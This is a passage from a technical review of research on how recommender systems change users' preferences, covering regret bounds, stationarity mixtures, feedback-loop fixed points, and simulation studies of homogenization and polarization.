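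The recommender doesn't need to know much about the user. Dean and Morgenstern describe a procedure that shows one item for a trial period, adds up the noisy ratings, and switches permanently to the opposite item if the total is negative. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the user's initial liking or disliking is at least 0.3, a trial of about 19 showings is enough for a run of 1,000 steps. Under this update rule, an item and its opposite have the same effect on preferences, so a trial with a disliked item makes the user like its opposite more even before the recommender switches. The procedure needs a pair of opposite items, and some items, such as cooking videos, have no clear opposite.

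### Can a recommender leave preferences where they are?

Because high ratings are easy to get in this model, Dean and Morgenstern propose a different goal, keeping the user's preferences stationary. The reward at each step is the drift measure described earlier, the inner product of the current and initial preferences, which is at most 1. This reward penalizes all change, including change the user might welcome.

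Always showing the closest item achieves this goal only if that item matches the user exactly. If the closest item is 30 degrees away, the user eventually moves the full 30 degrees and the reward falls to 0.87. Regret then grows by about 0.13 every step.

A mixture of items can do much better. Suppose the catalogue has a comedy with some documentary content, (0.92, 0.39), and a documentary with a little comedy, (0.12, 0.99). The user at (0.60, 0.80) is between them, 30 degrees from each. If the recommender picks one of them with equal probability at each step, their pulls on the user's preferences cancel on average.

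Mixing the two items also corrects deviations. Showing an item turns the user's preferences most when the item is about 45 degrees away. A closer item turns them less because there is less distance left to cover, and a more distant one turns them less because the user likes it less. When a user strays toward the first item, they move away from the second, so the first item's pull weakens and the second's strengthens. With $\eta = 0.1$, the preferences typically stay within about 7 degrees of where they started. Strict alternation would keep them within about 2.3 degrees, but Dean and Morgenstern analyse random mixtures because these fit existing mathematical results.

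For a general mixture that shows item $q_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, the expected preferences before rescaling are

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{p}_{t+1}] = (I + \eta S)\,p_t, \qquad S = \sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i q_i^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Repeated multiplication by $I + \eta S$ turns a vector toward the direction that $S$ stretches most, known as its dominant eigenvector. The method is to choose the probabilities so that this direction is the user's initial preference vector. In the example, $S$ multiplies the user's own direction by 0.75 and the direction at right angles to it by 0.25, so deviations shrink relative to the rest.

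This works only if the catalogue is rich enough. First, the initial preferences must be a combination of items with positive weights, where a disliked item can stand in for its opposite. Second, the items must be close enough to the user's initial preferences for those preferences to be the mixture's dominant direction. A pure comedy and a pure documentary meet the first requirement but are 90 degrees apart, so an equal mixture of them has no dominant direction. Each comedy multiplies the user's comedy entry by 1.1 relative to the documentary entry, and each documentary does the reverse. If a coin toss decides which to show, the balance wanders like a random walk, and the user eventually spends most of the time near one extreme or the other. If the two items were 60 degrees from the user on either side, the mixture would push the user away from their initial preferences until they liked one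 item and disliked the other. A standard optimization method can check whether suitable probabilities exist for a given user and catalogue.

With a suitable mixture, Dean and Morgenstern prove that regret for stationarity grows only logarithmically with time. The proof assumes that the user's step size shrinks as $\eta/(t+s)$, for constants $\eta$ and $s$, because with a constant step size each new item keeps nudging the preferences and they never settle. It also requires that no two items in the mixture have a negative inner product. The bound, which holds with high probability, is

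$$R(T) \le 4e^2(s+2)\left(1 + \log\frac{T+s}{s}\right)$$

Despite the logarithm, the regret bound is weak in practice because $s$ has to be large. The minimum value of $s$ depends on a constant for which the paper gives only an upper bound of 175. Even if that constant were 1, the 95% confidence bound in the two-item example would exceed one million after a million steps, and regret can't exceed one million by then anyway. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in the long run but guarantees nothing useful over a human lifetime of recommendations. The 7-degree estimate is a better guide to how the mixture behaves.

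Keeping the user's preferences stationary also reduces engagement. The user rates both items at about 0.87, so the mixture loses about 0.13 points of engagement at every step. A greedy recommender that kept recommending either item would lose less than one point in total. There is therefore no reason to use the mixture if the goal is to maximize ratings.

### Learning preferences that change when probed

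The recommender needs the user's initial preferences to design the mixture, but it receives only ratings. The user has to be shown an item to rate it, and with $\eta = 0.1$ a single showing can turn the preferences by up to 2.7 degrees. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the recommender can still work out the initial preferences if the items shown cover every attribute. With 50 attributes, this takes at least 50 showings.

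The proof assumes noiseless ratings and a known step size. It shows only that the solution is unique among nearby candidates, so a very different user might produce the same ratings. The paper leaves an estimation method for noisy ratings to future work.

Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, solve the related problem of estimating how preferences change when they follow a linear rule and each rating depends on both the item and the current preferences. If the recommender shows random items, the error in the estimated rule halves when the number of observations quadruples. This result requires the influence of past items to fade, but under biased assimilation early items can have a permanent effect, as with the users who start on either side of indifference.

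Estimating the preferences well may also conflict with steering them. Engineers often estimate the state of a system first and then act as if the estimate were correct. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, prove that this approach can fail when the action also determines what can be observed. The tutorial *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two controls, one that steers the system and another that only makes it observable. The standard controller never uses the second control, because using it is penalized and has no direct benefit, so the controller gets no information about the system. The tutorial lists combined learning and control among its open problems.

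The two-item mixture has a similar weakness. Suppose the user also likes music, but the recommender wrongly estimates that liking as zero. The recommender then shows only the two items with comedy and documentary content. Each showing strengthens those tastes, and rescaling shrinks the liking for music to a few percent of its original size within about 50 steps. The mixture was meant to keep the user's preferences unchanged, but it moves them toward the recommender's wrong estimate.

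## What happens when the recommender keeps learning from the user it is changing?

Dean and Morgenstern's greedy recommender is given the user's preferences from the start. When a recommender has to learn preferences while changing them, an early wrong estimate can become correct. If it wrongly estimates that a user likes documentaries, it shows more of them, and the user may come to like them.

### Two sides of one issue

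Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, study a very small version of this loop, with one reader, one news site and one political issue. The reader's opinion $o$ is a number between −1 and 1, and every article takes a position $p$ of either +1 or −1. After each article the opinion becomes

$$o_{t+1} = \alpha\, o_0 + \beta\, o_t + \gamma\, p_t$$

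where the three weights add up to 1. The initial opinion $o_0$ stays in the formula permanently, as a prejudice that keeps pulling the reader back. The article counts even if the reader doesn't open it, because the model assumes that a headline is enough to influence someone.

The reader clicks with probability $(1 + o\,p)/2$, so a reader at 0.30 clicks on 65% of positive articles and 35% of negative ones. The recommender first shows one article of each kind, then keeps a running click rate for each position. It shows an article from the position with the higher rate with probability $1-\epsilon$, and one from the other position otherwise. In most of the simulations, $\epsilon$ is 0.05.

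In nearly every run one position takes the lead and keeps it. If it is the positive one, the average article position is $1-2\epsilon$, or 0.90, and the expected opinion converges to

$$\frac{\alpha\, o_0 + \gamma\,(1-2\epsilon)}{\alpha + \gamma}$$

This is a weighted average of the prejudice and the typical article. If the negative position leads, the plus sign becomes a minus. The table gives the results for a reader who starts at 0.30, with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.15$.

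| What the reader mostly gets | Average opinion in the long run | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive articles | 0.60 | 77% |
| Negative articles | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| An even, random mix | 0.15 | 50% |

The same reader can thus end up on either side. The reader has about a 13% chance of clicking only the negative one of the first two articles, which puts the negative position in the lead. The recommender then shows mostly negative articles, the reader's opinion turns negative within a few steps, and the negative articles start to get the higher click rate that the recommender had attributed to them. This outcome is twice as far from the starting point as the positive one (0.60 against 0.30), although both are 0.45 from the random mix.

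A strong enough prejudice rules out the wrong turn. The negative position can keep its lead only if it makes the reader's opinion negative, which requires

$$o_0 < \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}(1-2\epsilon)$$

For the reader in the table, the limit is 0.90. If the prejudice has twice the weight of a new article, the limit falls to 0.45, and readers who start beyond it always end up on their own side. Rossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each starting opinion, and the results closely matched this limit. They assume in their formulas that one position stays ahead, but they did not prove that it must, and the leader changes early in some of their simulated runs. The opinion also keeps fluctuating around the fixed point, which is only an average. For example, a single negative article takes the reader from 0.60 to about 0.32.

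More randomness brings the opinion closer to what it would be under an even mix, but lowers the click rate. For a neutral reader with the same weights, $\epsilon = 0.05$ leads to an opinion of 0.45 in one direction or the other and a click rate 20 points above the random mix. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.275 halves the distortion but removes three quarters of the extra clicks, leaving a gain of 5 points.

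### Different outcomes with fixed tastes

Early luck can also matter when nobody's preferences change. Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated 4,000 users, each with a fixed probability of choosing each of 200 items. At every step the recommender showed each user one new item, recorded the choices and retrained on all the data so far.

When the recommender always showed the item with the highest predicted chance of being chosen, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. The recommender learned only about items it had shown, so its early errors determined which data it collected later. Occasionally recommending random items made popularity more stable, the predictions more accurate and the average item more popular.

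These differences are temporary by design. No user sees an item twice, so by the last step everyone has seen the whole catalogue and the order no longer matters. On a real platform with millions of items, users never see everything, so two groups could go on consuming different things even if their tastes were the same.

### From random steps to a differential equation

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *When Online Algorithms Influence the Environment*, analyse a loop with any number of items. The user has a preference vector $\psi$ and rates each item by the inner product plus some noise. The recommender assumes that $\psi$ never changes and fits an estimate $\theta$ to all past ratings by least squares, the method that minimizes the squared prediction errors. It then shows item $k$, which has attributes $w_k$, with probability

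$$\pi_k(\theta) = \frac{e^{a\,w_k^\top\theta}}{\sum_j e^{a\,w_j^\top\theta}}$$

The parameter $a$ sets how strongly the recommender exploits its estimate. At $a = 0$, it picks items at random. At $a = 8$, it shows an item about 2.2 times as often as one whose estimated liking is 0.1 lower.

Each showing moves the preferences a little way toward the item, whether or not the user likes it:

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \beta_t\,(w_{A_t} - \psi_t)$$

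Here $A_t$ is the item shown and $\beta_t$ is a step size that shrinks roughly as $1/t$. The shrinking step size reflects psychological research in which early experiences shape preferences most. The recommender's estimate changes at a similar rate, because each new rating is a smaller share of the data than the last.

These shrinking steps make it possible to replace the random process with a deterministic one. Every update consists of its expected value plus a random deviation that averages zero. The sum of the step sizes grows without limit, so the expected changes can carry the system any distance. The sum of their squares is finite, so the random deviations eventually stop mattering. In the long run the system behaves like the solution of these differential equations:

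$$\dot\theta = M(\psi - \theta), \qquad \dot\psi = \rho\Big(\sum_k \pi_k(\theta)\,w_k - \psi\Big)$$

The recommender's estimate moves toward the user's preferences, while the preferences move toward the average of the items that the recommender shows based on that estimate. The constant $\rho$ is the user's speed of change relative to the recommender's. The matrix $M$ compares what the recommender shows now with what it has shown in the past, which a third equation tracks. The method requires the probability of showing each item to vary smoothly with the estimate, so it does not cover the abrupt switch in the model of Rossi and colleagues.

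Time in these equations is logarithmic, so ten units correspond to about 22,000 recommendations and twenty units to about 485 million. The 2024 simulations run for 1,000 units, which is more recommendations than any user could receive in a lifetime. They show where preferences are heading, which may be far from where a user's preferences would be after a few years.

### How many places are there to settle?

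At a fixed point the estimate equals the preferences, so the recommender ends up with an accurate picture of the user even though it wrongly assumed that the user never changes. The preferences in turn equal the average item shown:

$$y = \sum_k \pi_k(y)\,w_k$$

At least one such point always exists. For the earlier catalogue of one pure comedy, (1, 0), and one pure documentary, (0, 1), solving the equation for several values of $a$ shows how many points there can be and where the user can settle.

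| Exploitation $a$ | Preferences for comedy and documentary at the stable fixed points |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 2.2 | (0.75, 0.25) or (0.25, 0.75) |
| 3 | (0.93, 0.07) or (0.07, 0.93) |
| 4 | (0.98, 0.02) or (0.02, 0.98) |

When $a$ is below 2, users end up with the same preferences wherever they start. Even a user who starts out devoted to documentaries ends up liking both kinds equally, because the recommender keeps showing a fairly even mix and the user's preferences shift toward it. When $a$ is above 2, the user's preferences settle near one of the items. The initial preferences influence which one, because they determine the first ratings.

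Lankireddy and colleagues prove that the fixed point is unique if

$$a < \frac{2}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

where $W$ is the table of item attributes and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the most that it can stretch a vector. For the two-item catalogue this gives exactly 2. In other cases the bound is very cautious. Adding an item halfway between the two, (0.71, 0.71), lowers it to 1, but in a simulation with those three items, three users with different initial preferences still converged to the same point at $a = 7$. They converged to different points only at $a = 8$. An item in the middle keeps users together because it appeals to both sides.

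As $a$ grows very large, the possible destinations approach the items. If all items have the same length, there is one stable fixed point near each of them, so the user comes to prefer whichever item the recommender has been showing. If the lengths differ, there may be fewer stable fixed points, because a user whose preferences match a short item will give a higher rating to a longer one that points the same way, and the recommender will switch to it.

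The paper also wrongly states that every fixed point is stable. The proof leaves out how the probability of showing each item changes with the estimate. For two items and $a$ above 2, an even split is still a fixed point, but it is unstable. Suppose the user moves slightly toward comedy. The recommender then shows more comedy, and the average item shown moves $a/2$ times as far as the user did. Since $a/2$ is more than 1, the average is now ahead of the user, who follows it further toward comedy.

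The same reasoning shows more generally that a fixed point is stable if $a$ times the variance of the items shown there is below 1 along every direction in which preferences could shift. A fixed point where the user sees almost nothing but comedy easily meets this condition, because the items barely vary. At $a = 3$, the largest value of this product is about 0.4 at the two outer points and 1.5 at the even split.

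The relative speed $\rho$ appears in neither the fixed-point equation nor this test, so slow and fast recommenders have the same possible end points, although speed might affect which of them a user reaches. The paper's simulations with $\rho$ at 0.01 and 10 ended at the same point, but they used the three-item catalogue at $a = 3$, where there seems to be only one possible end point.

Learning speed matters more when the recommender shares its estimate across users. In another simulation, with three users, the recommender's descriptions of the first and third were nearly identical, at (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01). When the third user made only 2% of the visits, the recommender had too little data to tell the two apart. It gave them similar recommendations, and their preferences became similar. The third user's preferences came to fit an estimate based mostly on another user's data. When the third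 user made 49% of the visits, the recommender learned the difference, and the two settled at different items.

### When the user stays ahead of the estimate

In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues the preferences have nowhere to settle. Their recommender gives each item a score $s$, the inner product of the item's features and the system's vector for the user, and predicts a positive reaction with probability $\sigma(s)$, the same S-shaped function as in the model of Jiang and colleagues. The user's actual probability is a little more extreme than the prediction. It is higher if the score is positive and lower if the score is negative, by an amount that depends on a sensitivity parameter $\gamma$ and on

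$$r(s) = K s\,e^{-s^2}, \qquad K \approx 2.33$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, a score of 1 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 and an actual probability of about 0.85. Because the user liked the item more than predicted, the recommender raises its estimate. But the user's preferences are defined relative to that estimate, so they rise too.

The estimate can stop changing only if the gap is zero for every item, which requires every score to be zero. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the zero user vector is the only fixed point if the items' features span all dimensions, meaning that no direction of taste is missing from the catalogue. They also prove that from any other starting point the user vector gets longer at every expected update, so it moves away from the fixed point.

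This result depends heavily on how the model defines the user. The user's preferences are always slightly ahead of the recommender's estimate, so the estimate can never catch up, and the model comes close to assuming that preferences never settle. The user has no tastes independent of the estimate that could limit the drift.

The growth can also be very slow. At a score of 3 the prediction is 0.95, and the user exceeds it by only about 0.00002, because $r(s)$ shrinks quickly once the user has a firm opinion, so items with high scores add almost nothing to further growth. This may explain why, with artificial items, a recommender that concentrated on high scores made the vector grow more slowly than one that explored.

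A longer user vector does not mean that every liking becomes stronger. The paper claims that it does when the features are decorrelated, meaning that no feature can be predicted from the others. Three item vectors of equal length at 120 degrees to each other are a counterexample. If their scores are 0.01, 1 and −1.01, the recommender shows the second item about two thirds of the time under the paper's softmax rule with sensitivity 1. The update moves the user vector toward that item and away from the first one, whose score falls from 0.01 to about −0.01 when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1. The proof does show that the sum of the squared scores grows. In the paper's simulations, the items separated into a group that the user almost always liked and a group that the user almost never liked.

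### Slower learning and demotion

Kalimeris and colleagues try to slow the amplification, but do not offer a way to create a stable fixed point. In one set of simulations, they either reduced the recommender's learning rate every 20 steps or gave each feature its own rate, which was lower for features with large values in the user vector. Both approaches slowed the growth of the vector and kept the recommendations more varied.

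This works in their model because the user follows the recommender's estimate, so the user changes more slowly when the estimate does. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, the user responds to the items shown, and slower learning doesn't change where the user's preferences can end up. Whether a platform could protect its users by learning more slowly therefore depends on which model is closer to how real users behave.

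Removing most of the objectionable content from the catalogue did not stop the loop either. In simulations with 100,000 items, Kalimeris and colleagues reduced the share of such items from 1% to as little as 0.1%. For users whose tastes initially matched those items, the probability of seeing one still rose throughout the run, because a positive reaction to ordinary items with similar features raised the scores of the objectionable ones.

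The alternative is to demote the content only for the users who see a lot of it. Facebook tested this on its video recommender with about 37,000 users per group. For users in the treatment group whose videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week, the company multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, these users saw progressively less of that content than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Facebook (2021) called the results "highly encouraging". They are evidence that demotion need not reduce engagement, but the trial measured what people saw and did, so it can't show whether anyone's tastes had been amplified or whether the treatment reversed that amplification.

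### One fixed point, many or none

For a reader with no initial leaning, the model of Rossi and colleagues always has two destinations, while the two-item catalogue has only one when $a$ is low. The difference comes from the recommender. The news recommender switches abruptly to whichever position is ahead, however small the lead. Suppose instead that it chose between the two positions by the softmax rule, using their click rates as scores. The fixed points would then satisfy

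$$o = \frac{\alpha\,o_0 + \gamma \tanh(a\,o/2)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

where $\tanh(a\,o/2)$ is the average position of the articles shown. If the prejudice has no weight ($\alpha = 0$), this is the same equation as in the two-item example, with $o$ as the difference between the user's two preferences, and the single fixed point splits in two at $a = 2$. If the prejudice has as much weight as a new article, a neutral reader keeps a single fixed point until $a = 4$. A lasting pull toward the initial opinion thus allows the recommender to exploit its estimate twice as strongly before chance can decide which side the reader ends up on.

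The user's preferences can therefore end up in different places only if the recommender reacts to small differences in estimated liking strongly enough to overcome whatever holds the user in place. Dean and Morgenstern's greedy recommender is the extreme case, because it always shows the top item and nothing pulls the user back. The fixed "inherent" preferences in Chee and colleagues' model play a role similar to the prejudice here.

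A model has no stable fixed point when nothing in its update rule stops the drift. If the rule moves a user toward the items shown, the user can go no further than the items themselves. In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, and for the self-reinforcing items of Jiang and colleagues, each positive response makes the next more likely, with no target at which the process stops. The two kinds of rule can make similar predictions over a few weeks, since under both a user who watches horror films comes to like them more. After hundreds of films, the first kind leaves little room for further drift, while the second lets it continue.

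## Do greedy recommenders make simulated users more alike or more divided?

Simulated users become more alike under some greedy recommenders and more divided under others, and both can happen in the same run. Under Dean and Morgenstern's greedy recommender, users who share a closest item end up with identical preferences, while users with different closest items can move apart. Whether a researcher finds homogenization or division can therefore depend on which users they compare.

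Studies also differ in whether they measure what users consume or what they like, and in whether they measure the variety within one user's history or the overlap between users. The results also depend on whether all users share one recommender model, so that one person's clicks change another's recommendations, or each user has a separate one.

### More alike in behaviour, with the same tastes

Users can become more alike without any preference drift. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated 100 users, each with a fixed utility between 0 and 1 for every item. Users know about 98% of an item's utility before they choose it, while the recommender has to infer it from their choices. At each step, a user picks, from the items they haven't yet consumed, the one with the highest value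 of $n^{-0.8}P$, where $P$ is the known utility and $n$ is the item's position in the recommended ranking. A user therefore picks the tenth-ranked item over the first only if its known utility is more than 6.3 times as high.

The simulation covers four common types of algorithm, which rank items by popularity, by how well their attributes match the user's profile, by what the user's friends consumed, and by matrix factorization. The two benchmarks are a random ranking and an ideal recommender that ranks items by their true utility.

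To measure similarity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user whose representation in the recommender was most similar. They then calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users consumed divided by the number that at least one of them consumed. If two users consumed 90 items each and had 30 in common, the index is 30/150, or 0.20. They subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal recommender from this figure. People with similar tastes should consume similar things, so only the excess counts as unnecessary homogenization. Lucherini and colleagues later used the Jaccard index in their replication.

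When the algorithms trained only once, halfway through the run, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations and then returned to the ideal level. When the algorithms retrained at every iteration, all four raised the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in utility. The replication found the same contrast. Random pairs of users also became more alike, most under the popularity ranking and least under attribute matching.

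Users with more excess overlap tended to get less utility. Chaney and colleagues suggest that users with unusual tastes may suffer most, because the algorithms represent them poorly and steer them toward other people's favourites. But these users' tastes have not changed, so they would go back to choosing by them if the platform removed the ranking.

### Profiles that move toward the majority

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated a similar feedback loop with real film ratings. The ratings, about a million from the MovieLens website, came from 4,331 men and 1,709 women. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users accepted some of them, mostly from the top of the list, and the algorithm retrained on the users' records with the accepted films added.

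All three algorithms in the study recommended more and more popular films. The paper gives a short derivation of this effect. Suppose the films that users accept are more popular than the films already on record, by an average of $\theta$. Adding $K$ ratings to a record of $D$ ratings then raises the record's average popularity by

$$\frac{K\theta}{D+K}$$

and the algorithm learns from this more popular record in the next round. The derivation assumes that recommendations always stay more popular than the record. It therefore explains the growth but does not prove that it must continue.

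Mansoury and colleagues also calculated the share of each genre in users' records. These genre profiles moved further from their starting point in every round, and the gap between men's and women's profiles shrank sharply. Women's profiles approached the initial average of the whole population, which mostly reflected the men because they had supplied 75% of the ratings. Men's profiles moved slightly away from that average. Mansoury and colleagues state that these are changes in how the system represents users' tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

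Part of the convergence is arithmetic. If a man and a woman who have each rated 100 films both accept the same 20 new ones, the difference between their genre shares shrinks by a sixth, whether or not they like the films. Women's profiles also moved further from their starting points than men's. The paper presents this as a stronger effect on the minority group, but the women had rated 144 films on average and the men 174, so the same number of new films changes a woman's profile more.

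In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) used MovieLens data to study how varied each user's recommendations were. They described films by their relevance to 1,128 tags, such as "futuristic" and "humorous", and calculated the average distance between the films recommended to each user. In a simulation with 100 recommendations per round, this distance fell from 6.75 to 6.30 by the tenth round. That is only a 7% fall after 1,000 recommendations, though the paper calls the impact "profound".

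The users in this simulation accept every recommendation and give exactly the rating the algorithm predicted. They have no tastes of their own that could contradict the algorithm's estimates, so each round confirms them. Noordeh and colleagues also tested whether users could widen their recommendations by entering certain ratings, such as high marks for films unlike any they had watched. None of these methods made a significant difference.

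### Broader baskets, fewer products

One user's consumption can become more varied while the population's becomes more concentrated. Suppose three shoppers each buy a different product, and a recommender then leads them all to add the same bestseller. Each basket now holds two products instead of one, but the baskets overlap and the bestseller makes up half of all sales.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, report this pattern for a simulated online shop. They started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories and simulated 24 more months. For each purchase, the user picks from the recommender's list of 20 categories with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the user chooses from a mixture of categories that are popular overall, ones they have often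 bought before and unfamiliar ones. The recommender retrains every month.

The paper measures diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are purchased equally often and approaches 1 when one item accounts for nearly all purchases. The coefficient for a typical user's purchases fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm, between no adoption and full adoption. But purchases across the catalogue became more concentrated under most algorithms, which fits the results of an earlier field experiment at an online retailer.

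Whether users became more alike depended on the algorithm. At full adoption, the average overlap between users was 110% higher under LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and 33% lower under NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm tested. Both algorithms learn from all users' purchases, so sharing a model does not by itself make users more alike.

The claim that individual purchases became broader is doubtful, because a user's Gini coefficient covers only the categories the user has bought. Someone who buys two categories five times each scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse. Someone who buys coffee eight times and two other categories once each scores 0.47, despite buying more categories. LightGCN limited everyone's new purchases to 20 categories at full adoption, yet individual diversity increased by this measure.

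Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and on listening data from the music website Last.fm. The Amazon results at the end of the run largely confirmed the earlier ones. Higher adoption generally went with more concentrated demand, and under three algorithms the overlap between users more than doubled. Individual purchases became only slightly more even. On Last.fm, individual listening became much more even, but concentration and overlap changed little. The authors note that under one algorithm, listeners were spreading their plays more evenly over what they already listened to rather than exploring new music.

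At a fixed adoption rate, individual consumption became less even from month to month, under every algorithm and in both datasets. Barlacchi and colleagues report this decline at all adoption rates, and the rates they tested include zero, at which users ignore the recommender. The decline is therefore comparable to natural drift. Measured against that baseline, higher adoption still tended to make individual consumption more even, especially on Last.fm, so the decline does not support their conclusion that the diversification in end-of-run comparisons is illusory.

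The Gini coefficient can also rise when a user's habits stay the same, because it covers the whole purchase history. Suppose a user buys coffee half the time and each of ten other categories 5% of the time. After one purchase of coffee and one of pens, the coefficient is 0. After many purchases it approaches 0.41.

### Two poles from the same content

None of the studies above gives users a preference vector that changes. In models that do, a population can split into two camps even when everyone sees the same content and there is no personalization at all. Hązła and colleagues prove this for the update rule that Dean and Morgenstern later used. If everyone receives the same random messages $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_t$, a user who starts at $p_0$ ends up at a vector proportional to

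$$(I+\eta\, q_t q_t^\top)\cdots(I+\eta\, q_1 q_1^\top)\,p_0$$

This formula multiplies every user's initial preferences by the same matrices. As messages accumulate, the product of these matrices stretches one direction more and more relative to the others. Each user's preferences therefore turn toward a common direction or its opposite, depending on where the user started. New messages keep changing these two directions, but users whose preferences point the same way stay aligned with each other.

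The proof follows the angle between two users. If messages are equally likely to point in any direction, the angle stays the same on average, but it keeps fluctuating until it settles at 0 or 180 degrees. Because the average stays constant, two users who start 60 degrees apart have a one-in-three chance of becoming opposites, since 60 is a third of 180. If the initial preferences are spread evenly in all directions, the two camps are about equal in size.

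Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, prove that a lasting split also occurs in some variants of the model, including one where only the direction of a user's reaction matters, not its strength, and one where users also influence one another. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange*, a 2024 paper on people who influence one another directly, finds that even a modest form of biased assimilation is enough to align their opinions across several topics.

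The split does not last if all the messages are at right angles to one another. Suppose a coin toss before each showing decides whether everyone sees a pure comedy or a pure documentary, and the step size is 0.1. After 10,000 showings, one genre is typically ahead by about 80, so that genre's entry in every preference vector has grown by a factor of about 2,000 relative to the other entry. Almost everyone is then close to a pole. But the lead eventually disappears, and all users return to exactly their starting preferences whenever the two genres have been shown equally often.

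The same two users can also be near-opposites at one time and nearly identical at another. Users at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) disagree only about comedy, so they are near-opposites when comedy is far ahead and nearly identical when documentaries are far ahead. Gaitonde and colleagues call this weak polarization, because the population is very likely to be close to two poles at any late time but never stays there permanently.

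### When everyone gets their own favourite

A greedy recommender shows each user the item closest to their preferences, so different users can drift toward as many different items as the catalogue contains. Users can therefore become more divided when shared content would have made them more alike, or the reverse. The table shows both cases for a catalogue of one pure comedy, (1, 0), and one pure documentary, (0, 1). It gives each user's preferences as an angle from pure comedy.

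| Starting angles of the two users | Gap at the start | Gap if both see only comedies | Gap if each sees their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° and 50° | 10° | 0° | 90° |
| 80° and 100° | 20° | 180° | 0° |

The users at 40 and 50 degrees like both genres. Comedies would bring them together, but the greedy recommender drives them apart by showing a comedy to one and a documentary to the other. The user at 80 degrees slightly likes comedy and the one at 100 degrees slightly dislikes it, so comedies would push them to opposite poles. Both prefer documentaries, so the greedy recommender shows them documentaries and brings them together.

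In this model, personalized content is a more believable cause of division than shared content. It divides users as long as they move toward what they like, while the split under shared content depends on the less plausible assumption that people move away from what they dislike, which has little experimental support.

### Personal feeds and viral videos

In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, Davidson and Ye (2025) vary how much the recommender's decision depends on other users. They simulate 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1 and show each user one video per step for 1,000 steps. The recommender scores each possible stance by how much this user has liked and watched it and by its share of all users' recent likes. A weight $\omega$ sets the importance of the shared part. The recommender then chooses by the softmax rule, without considering how the video will affect later engagement.

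After watching a fraction $w$ of a video with stance $c$, the user's opinion becomes

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,\big[w\,c + (1-w)\,x_t\big] + 0.1\,x_0$$

where $x_0$ is the initial opinion. Users watch more of a video if it is on their side of the issue, and exactly half if it is neutral.

Davidson and Ye's simulations, averaged over 50 runs for each setting, show that the same users can become more alike or more divided depending on how much the recommender relies on general popularity. With 11 possible stances and $\omega$ below 0.5, the feed was mostly personal and opinions became more spread out, especially in a population that started mostly neutral. With $\omega$ above 0.5, one stance usually went viral and opinions converged.

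The convergence is so strong partly because of how the model treats neutral videos. With $c = 0$ and $w = 0.5$, the formula shrinks every opinion to 18% of its initial value, so a user who starts at 0.8 ends up at about 0.15. This assumes that people with strong views watch half of every neutral video, when they might well skip them. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that their rule for neutral content needs work. Opinions also gathered around the viral stance in an example run with four possible stances, none of them neutral.

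Another set of simulations gave the personal and shared parts equal weight, offered 21 stances and varied how selective the recommender was. At the most selective settings, the average squared opinion in the initially neutral population rose by 69%, so the typical distance from neutral grew from 0.38 to about 0.49. That is close to the 0.52 at which a second, already polarized population started. The same recommender made that population less polarized, so starting opinions can determine whether polarization rises or falls.

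Polarization also depended on the number of available stances, and was greatest when the only options were −1 and 1. Under the formula, a user who starts at 0.2 and sees only videos with a stance of 1 ends up at 0.92. With three to nine stances, polarization fell because one stance tended to go viral. With 11 or more, users received videos close to their initial opinions, and those opinions changed little. The news recommender of Rossi and colleagues also offers only two extreme positions, so its readers' extreme opinions may partly reflect a lack of moderate articles.

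### Feeds made of friends' posts

Users can also become more alike and more divided at the same time when they supply the content. Perra and Rocha (2018), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation*, simulated 100,000 users who hold opinion A or B and post it to their friends. A user's timeline shows up to 20 of the waiting posts, and the user then adopts A with a probability equal to A's share of the timeline. They compared random and date-ordered timelines with a personalized one that first shows posts matching the user's current opinion.

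When 20% of users started with A, this share stayed about the same under the random and date-ordered timelines but fell to between 6% and 9% under personalization. To see why, suppose 40 posts are waiting for each user, 8 for A and 32 for B. Under personalization, a user who holds A sees all 8 posts for A and 12 for B, and switches with probability 0.6. A user who holds B sees only posts for B and never switches. Under random selection, users with A switch with probability 0.8 and users with B with probability 0.2, but four times as many users hold B, so about the same number switch in each direction.

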